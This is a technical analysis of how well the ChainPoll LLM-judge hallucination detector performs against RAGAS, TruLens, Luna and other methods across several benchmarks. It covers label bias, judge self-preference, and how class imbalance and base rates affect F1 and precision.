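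The results are some evidence that GPT-4's labels did not create ChainPoll's lead. On TriviaQA and COVID-QA, where GPT-4 was the sole annotator, ChainPoll beats the best rival by 0.063 and 0.058. Its margin is larger on DROP, at 0.072, and on Open Assistant, at 0.142. If agreement between GPT models were the main cause of the lead, the margin would more likely be larger on the two datasets that GPT-4 labeled alone.

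Another concern is that model judges may favour their own output. Liu and colleagues found an early sign of this in 2023, when G-Eval with GPT-4 scored GPT-3.5's summaries higher on average than summaries by professional writers, even where human judges preferred the writers' work. They noted that people agreed very little on these comparisons, but also suggested that a model might apply the same standards when writing and evaluating.

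Later research confirms the bias and shows that it varies widely. *UDA* (2025) compared models' ratings of their own answers with other judges' ratings and found differences from −38% to +90% on the ArenaHard benchmark, which means some models underrate themselves. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) treats self-preference as especially worrying among the known biases because it can directly undermine the validity of an evaluation. However, a high score for a model's own text does not prove bias, because the text may simply be better, as *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) points out.

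Much of this research concerns which answer a judge prefers, often on open-ended tasks, as in *Beyond the Surface* (2025). With ChainPoll, the judge answers a narrower question about one response at a time, so the size of the bias may differ. If GPT-3.5 Turbo were equally lenient towards everything it wrote, the scores would shift but the ranking would not, and ChainPoll's AUROC on RealHall would stay the same because AUROC depends only on the ranking. If it were more lenient towards its own errors than a different judge would be, the AUROC would fall. Self-preference is therefore more likely to have hurt ChainPoll in this comparison than to have helped it.

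The risk is greater for someone who uses ChainPoll to choose between models. A judge that scores its own model family leniently could give one model a better average score than another with the same rate of hallucination. A judge unrelated to either model would avoid that bias, and the findings of Tan and colleagues suggest it would also share fewer of the models' consistent errors.

### The mixed result on SummEval

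Friel and Sanyal left SummEval out of RealHall but still ran some of the methods on it. They used two measures of rank correlation to compare each method's scores with human ratings of whether a summary was consistent with its source. On both measures, 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none.

| Method | Spearman | Kendall |
|---|---|---|
| GPTScore | 0.460 | 0.366 |
| Perplexity alone | 0.458 | 0.364 |
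| UniEval | 0.441 | 0.354 |
| ChainPoll | 0.427 | 0.383 |
| G-Eval | 0.309 | 0.252 |

ChainPoll ranks fourth of five by Spearman correlation and first by Kendall correlation. Ties may partly explain the first place. Liu and colleagues warn that a method that gives many responses the same score can get a higher Kendall correlation without being a better evaluator, and ChainPoll can give only six different scores when it polls five times.

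Perplexity measures how improbable a text is according to a model. It does almost exactly as well as GPTScore, so GPTScore's added instruction contributes very little. Friel and Sanyal attribute both methods' strong performance to the age of the summaries. SummEval's summaries come from 24 systems, all weaker than the leading models of 2023, and a few of them produced many of the inconsistent summaries. Some of their output is barely coherent, such as a sports report in which a football team plays against itself. A modern model assigns such text a low probability, so perplexity can detect it without checking any facts. GPTScore's average of only 0.524 on RealHall, where stronger models wrote the responses, supports this explanation.

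G-Eval's result is harder to explain. Friel and Sanyal measured a Spearman correlation for consistency of 0.309, while Liu and colleagues had reported 0.386 with GPT-3.5 and 0.507 with GPT-4. Friel and Sanyal used GPT-3.5 Turbo instead of the original GPT-3.5 model, text-davinci-003, and expected the change to help. Their figures for GPTScore and UniEval are close to those in Liu and colleagues' paper, so the shortfall is specific to G-Eval, and G-Eval's RealHall scores may also understate how well the method works.

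## How the metrics have performed in later tests

The 2023 comparison left out RAGAS and TruLens, two rival tools for evaluating RAG systems. Each has a score that serves the same purpose as context adherence, but they assess a response piece by piece, while a ChainPoll judge assesses it as a whole. Galileo later compared all three, and the results depended heavily on the test.

### How RAGAS and TruLens score a response

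RAGAS's faithfulness score is the fraction of statements in a response that the context supports. A language model first breaks the response into short statements without seeing the context. It then judges whether the context supports each statement, without seeing the original response.

To compute its groundedness score, TruLens splits the response into sentences and prompts a model to quote the part of the context that supports each one, then rate the "information overlap" from 0 to 10. TruLens averages the ratings and converts the result to a scale from 0 to 1.

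Galileo illustrates the weakness of these methods with a question about which important risk factors for infection the "second case-controlled study" found. The response named hospitalization in the preceding 90 days, living in a nursing home, and antibiotic use. The medical documents in the example mentioned all three but did not attribute them to that study. ChainPoll gave the response a score of 0, with the explanation that the document about the study listed no specific risk factors.

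RAGAS gave the same response a perfect score of 1.0. It had split the response into four statements. One was that the second study identified risk factors, and the other three named the factors. The model found some support for each statement somewhere in the documents. The error was in the link between the study and the factors, and none of the four statements contained that link.

TruLens did not have this splitting problem, because the response was a single sentence. Its model quoted a passage that named two of the factors and rated the overlap 8 out of 10. Galileo blames the high score on the lack of a reasoning step, since the model never had to check whether the quoted passage was about the right study.

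Galileo chose this example to promote its own product, and it involves old versions of both rivals. It shows that splitting a response can hide an error, but not how often this happens. Splitting also forces the model to check every statement, which helps because a model that judges a long response as a whole may miss one unsupported detail.

Galileo reports other faults that later versions may have fixed. RAGAS always gave 0 to responses such as "I don't know", even when the context lacked the answer, usually because it found no statements to check. In one TruLens run, line breaks in the context led the model to grade sentences from the context instead of the response.

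### Galileo's 2024 test with GPT-4 Turbo's labels

Belyi and colleagues compared ChainPoll with RAGAS 0.1.7 and TruLens 0.13.4 in their 2024 paper on Luna, running all three with GPT-3.5 Turbo. The test questions came from customer support, finance, law, biomedicine and general knowledge. GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku wrote the responses, and GPT-4 Turbo labelled them.

ChainPoll had an AUROC of 0.74, compared with 0.66 for a single GPT-3.5 prompt, 0.61 for RAGAS and 0.56 for TruLens. Luna did best, with 0.80. ChainPoll beat RAGAS and TruLens in all five fields. TruLens scored only 0.34 on legal questions, which is worse than guessing, but it beat RAGAS on biomedicine and general knowledge. *RAGBench* (2024), a benchmark from Galileo's researchers, also reports higher scores for TruLens than for RAGAS on three datasets from those two fields, PubMedQA, CovidQA and HotpotQA.

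The labels may have favoured ChainPoll because they came from GPT-4 Turbo, and Galileo selects its ChainPoll prompts partly by how well their results match annotations from GPT-4, a related model. The labelling rules may also have hurt RAGAS. Belyi and colleagues told GPT-4 Turbo that if a response said the context lacked enough information, it should label that statement as supported. The rule is sensible, but if RAGAS 0.1.7 still gave such responses a score of 0, each one counted against it.

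### The human-labelled RAGTruth test

Belyi and colleagues also used RAGTruth, a collection of 18,000 RAG responses labeled by human experts. It covers question answering, news summarization and data-to-text writing, in which a model turns structured data into prose. Belyi and colleagues ran ChainPoll, RAGAS, TruLens and Luna themselves, choosing the cut-off that gave each method its best overall F1. They took the other results from RAGTruth's developers. The table gives F1 as a percentage for six of the nine methods.

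| Method | Question answering | Data-to-text | Summarization | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luna | 51.3 | 75.9 | 52.5 | 65.4 |
| TruLens | 36.6 | 79.0 | 44.5 | 60.4 |
| SelfCheckGPT | 43.7 | 74.8 | 40.1 | 58.8 |
| Single GPT-3.5 prompt | 30.8 | 77.4 | 37.1 | 52.9 |
| RAGAS | 35.7 | 61.9 | 40.8 | 52.0 |
| ChainPoll | 40.5 | 49.6 | 46.9 | 46.7 |

ChainPoll had the lowest overall F1 of the nine methods, even though it did better than the single prompt, RAGAS and TruLens on both question answering and summarization. Its low overall score comes mainly from data-to-text writing.

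Hallucinations are so common in the data-to-text task that a detector can get a high F1 by flagging every response. A single GPT-4 Turbo prompt caught every hallucinated response with a precision of 64.3%, which gives an F1 of 78.3. Flagging every response would give the same figures if 64.3% of them contained hallucinations. Only two of the nine methods had a higher F1.

ChainPoll flagged few data-to-text responses but was usually right about them, with a precision of 84.6% and a recall of 35.1%. If the 64.3% hallucination rate is correct, the single GPT-3.5 prompt flagged about 96% of the hallucinated responses and 92% of the sound ones, so its flags were almost worthless. ChainPoll separated the two groups better, flagging 35% of the hallucinated responses and about 12% of the sound ones, yet its F1 was 28 points lower. It is still a poor safeguard for this task because it missed almost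 two thirds of the hallucinations.

Judging by the published recall figures, about 60% of the hallucinated responses came from data-to-text writing, so that task had a large effect on the overall scores. On the other two tasks combined, ChainPoll has an F1 of about 44, ahead of SelfCheckGPT at 42, TruLens at 39, RAGAS at 38 and the single prompt at 34. These figures are rough because the cut-offs were chosen with data-to-text included.

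GPT-4 Turbo's labels may explain why ChainPoll did well in the other test, but comparing the two tests cannot isolate the effect of the labels, because the tests also differ in their responses, tasks and measures. F1, unlike AUROC, depends on how common hallucinations are. On RAGTruth's question answering, the task most like the other test, ChainPoll still beat RAGAS and TruLens by 4 to 5 points. A fair way to test the effect of the labels would be to have GPT-4 Turbo label the RAGTruth responses too, then score each detector against both sets of labels.

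### An independent test with a newer judge

The best independent evidence comes from *ReDeEP* (2024), which proposes a detector based on a model's internal workings. The paper compares its detector with ChainPoll, RAGAS and TruLens, all run with GPT-4o-mini, and its researchers had no product competing with any of the three. They asked the ChainPoll judge five times per response. Galileo has not published its prompt, so they presumably wrote or adapted their own.

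They used RAGTruth responses from three Llama models, with human labels. Each cell in the table gives AUROC, then F1.

| Method | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChainPoll | 0.67 / 0.71 | 0.74 / 0.73 | 0.67 / 0.58 |
| RAGAS | 0.73 / 0.67 | 0.75 / 0.67 | 0.68 / 0.51 |
| TruLens | 0.65 / 0.66 | 0.71 / 0.69 | 0.65 / 0.51 |
| Single prompt | – / 0.67 | – / 0.69 | – / 0.57 |
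| SelfCheckGPT | – / 0.46 | – / 0.46 | – / 0.51 |

ChainPoll has the highest F1 of these five methods for all three models, whereas it came last in Galileo's own RAGTruth test. The newer judge may explain much of the change, but the responses also came from a different mix of models. RAGAS has a higher AUROC than ChainPoll for all three models, though only slightly for two of them. The comparison with SelfCheckGPT may be unreliable, because the paper reports identical SelfCheckGPT results, to four decimal places, for the two Llama 2 models, possibly through a copying error.

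Polling and the reasoning prompt together raised F1 by 0.01 to 0.04 over the single prompt. On Dolly, another dataset in the paper, ChainPoll beat RAGAS and TruLens on AUROC for only one of the three models. But *TPA* (2025), a paper on a later detector, reports that this dataset has 100 examples, which is too few to reliably rank methods with similar scores.

RAGTruth's mix of tasks also complicates these results. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) reports hallucinations in 95% of Llama 2 13B's data-to-text responses and 88% of Llama 3 8B's. A detector could therefore get a good AUROC over all the tasks just by giving data-to-text responses higher scores. On Llama 2 13B, the same paper reports an AUROC of 0.81 for a "naïve classifier" and 0.74 for ChainPoll.

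There seems to be no newer independent test of ChainPoll by name. *TPA* lists ChainPoll among its baselines but repeats the figures from *ReDeEP*, and *LettuceDetect* (2025) repeats the figures from Belyi and colleagues. *InterpDetect* (2025) reports new runs of RAGAS and TruLens, but not of ChainPoll. The current figures come from Galileo and Splunk.

### Current results for correctness

Splunk's *Correctness* reports an F1 of 0.90 for GPT-4.1, measured against human expert labels on an internal dataset. This F1 is for recognising true responses, which made up 565 of the 847 in the test. A judge that called every response true would detect no hallucinations but would still have an F1 of 0.80, with a precision of 67% and a recall of 100%.

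The results for false responses matter more for detecting hallucinations. GPT-4.1 caught 203 of the 282 false responses (72%) and wrongly flagged 36 true ones, for an F1 of 0.78 on false responses. Splunk's table also covers Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash, and GPT-4.1-mini with three judges, whose F1 scores for true responses range from 0.89 to 0.92. The table leaves out GPT-4o, which the product uses for this metric.

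A judge's mistakes can also distort comparisons between models. Galileo's *LLM Hallucination Index* ranked 11 models by their average ChainPoll scores. In one of the index's own examples, GPT-4 answered "Mozart" when asked who composed the tune of "Twinkle, Twinkle, Little Star", and received a correctness score of 0.99, although Mozart only wrote variations on an existing French melody. Four models scored 0.59 or 0.60 on questions without supplied documents, so even small errors could change the order.

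Galileo says it used extensive human annotation to confirm ChainPoll's reliability for each type of task. The Index page gives ChainPoll with GPT-4o an AUROC of 0.86, but this is hard to interpret because the page also lists random guessing at 0.60, when it should score 0.5. A later edition of the Index again used ChainPoll, with GPT-4o as the judge, according to *Models Ranked for Hallucinations*, a DeepLearning.AI article.

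### Current results for context adherence

Goel and colleagues compared Luna-2 with ChainPoll running GPT-4.1 three times per response. For context adherence, ChainPoll had an F1 of 0.96 and Luna-2 had 0.95. Llama 3.2 3B, Luna-2's base model, scored 0.43 without Luna-2's extra training.

The two high scores are less impressive than they look because the test set was unbalanced, with about 4,400 adherent responses and 600 non-adherent ones. If F1 measures how well a method recognises adherent responses, labelling every response adherent would score about 0.94. The paper doesn't specify whether F1 measures this, but its other results strongly suggest that it does. Three of the seven base models that Goel and colleagues trained had a precision of 0.87 and a recall of 1.00, which is what they would get by labelling nearly every response adherent.

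On that reading, the published precision and recall for Luna-2 imply that it caught only about half of the non-adherent responses. Goel and colleagues give no precision or recall for ChainPoll, and with an F1 of 0.96 on this test set, it could have caught anywhere from about a third of the non-adherent responses to all of them. The near tie between the two methods is therefore weak evidence about which one is better at finding hallucinations.

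Splunk's own test is more informative because it used 500 supported and 500 unsupported responses. GPT-4.1 caught 89.2% of the unsupported responses and wrongly flagged 10.2% of the supported ones. About 90% of the responses it flagged were unsupported, but that figure depends on half of the responses in the test being unsupported.

In practice, hallucinations are often much rarer. If a share $\pi$ of responses contain hallucinations, the judge catches a share $r$ of those, and it wrongly flags a share $f$ of the sound ones, then

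$$\text{precision} = \frac{r\pi}{r\pi + f(1-\pi)} .$$

If 50 of 1,000 responses contained hallucinations, then at Splunk's error rates the judge would correctly flag about 45 of them and wrongly flag about 97 of the other 950. Roughly two-thirds of the 142 flagged responses would be false positives.

A rate of 5% is realistic for some uses. In the data that Belyi and colleagues assembled, GPT-4 Turbo found hallucinations in 5% of the finance responses, 6% of the legal ones and 22% of those in customer support. At 22%, about 71% of the same judge's flags would be correct. Even at 5%, a reviewer would find about nine tenths of the hallucinations by checking the 142 flagged responses instead of all 1,000. Automatically blocking every flagged response would be harder to justify, because it would withhold about one in ten of the responses that contain no hallucination.

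These calculations assume that Splunk's error rates carry over to the user's own data. *Mycelium* (2026) warns that hallucination benchmarks define and measure hallucination so differently that their scores are hard to compare. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) tested five detectors, including language-model judges but not ChainPoll by name, and found that their F1 was 0.09 to 0.23 lower on contexts of more than 5,000 characters than on short ones. A company that searches long contracts or manuals should therefore measure the judge's error rates on a labelled sample of its own responses before relying on the published ones.
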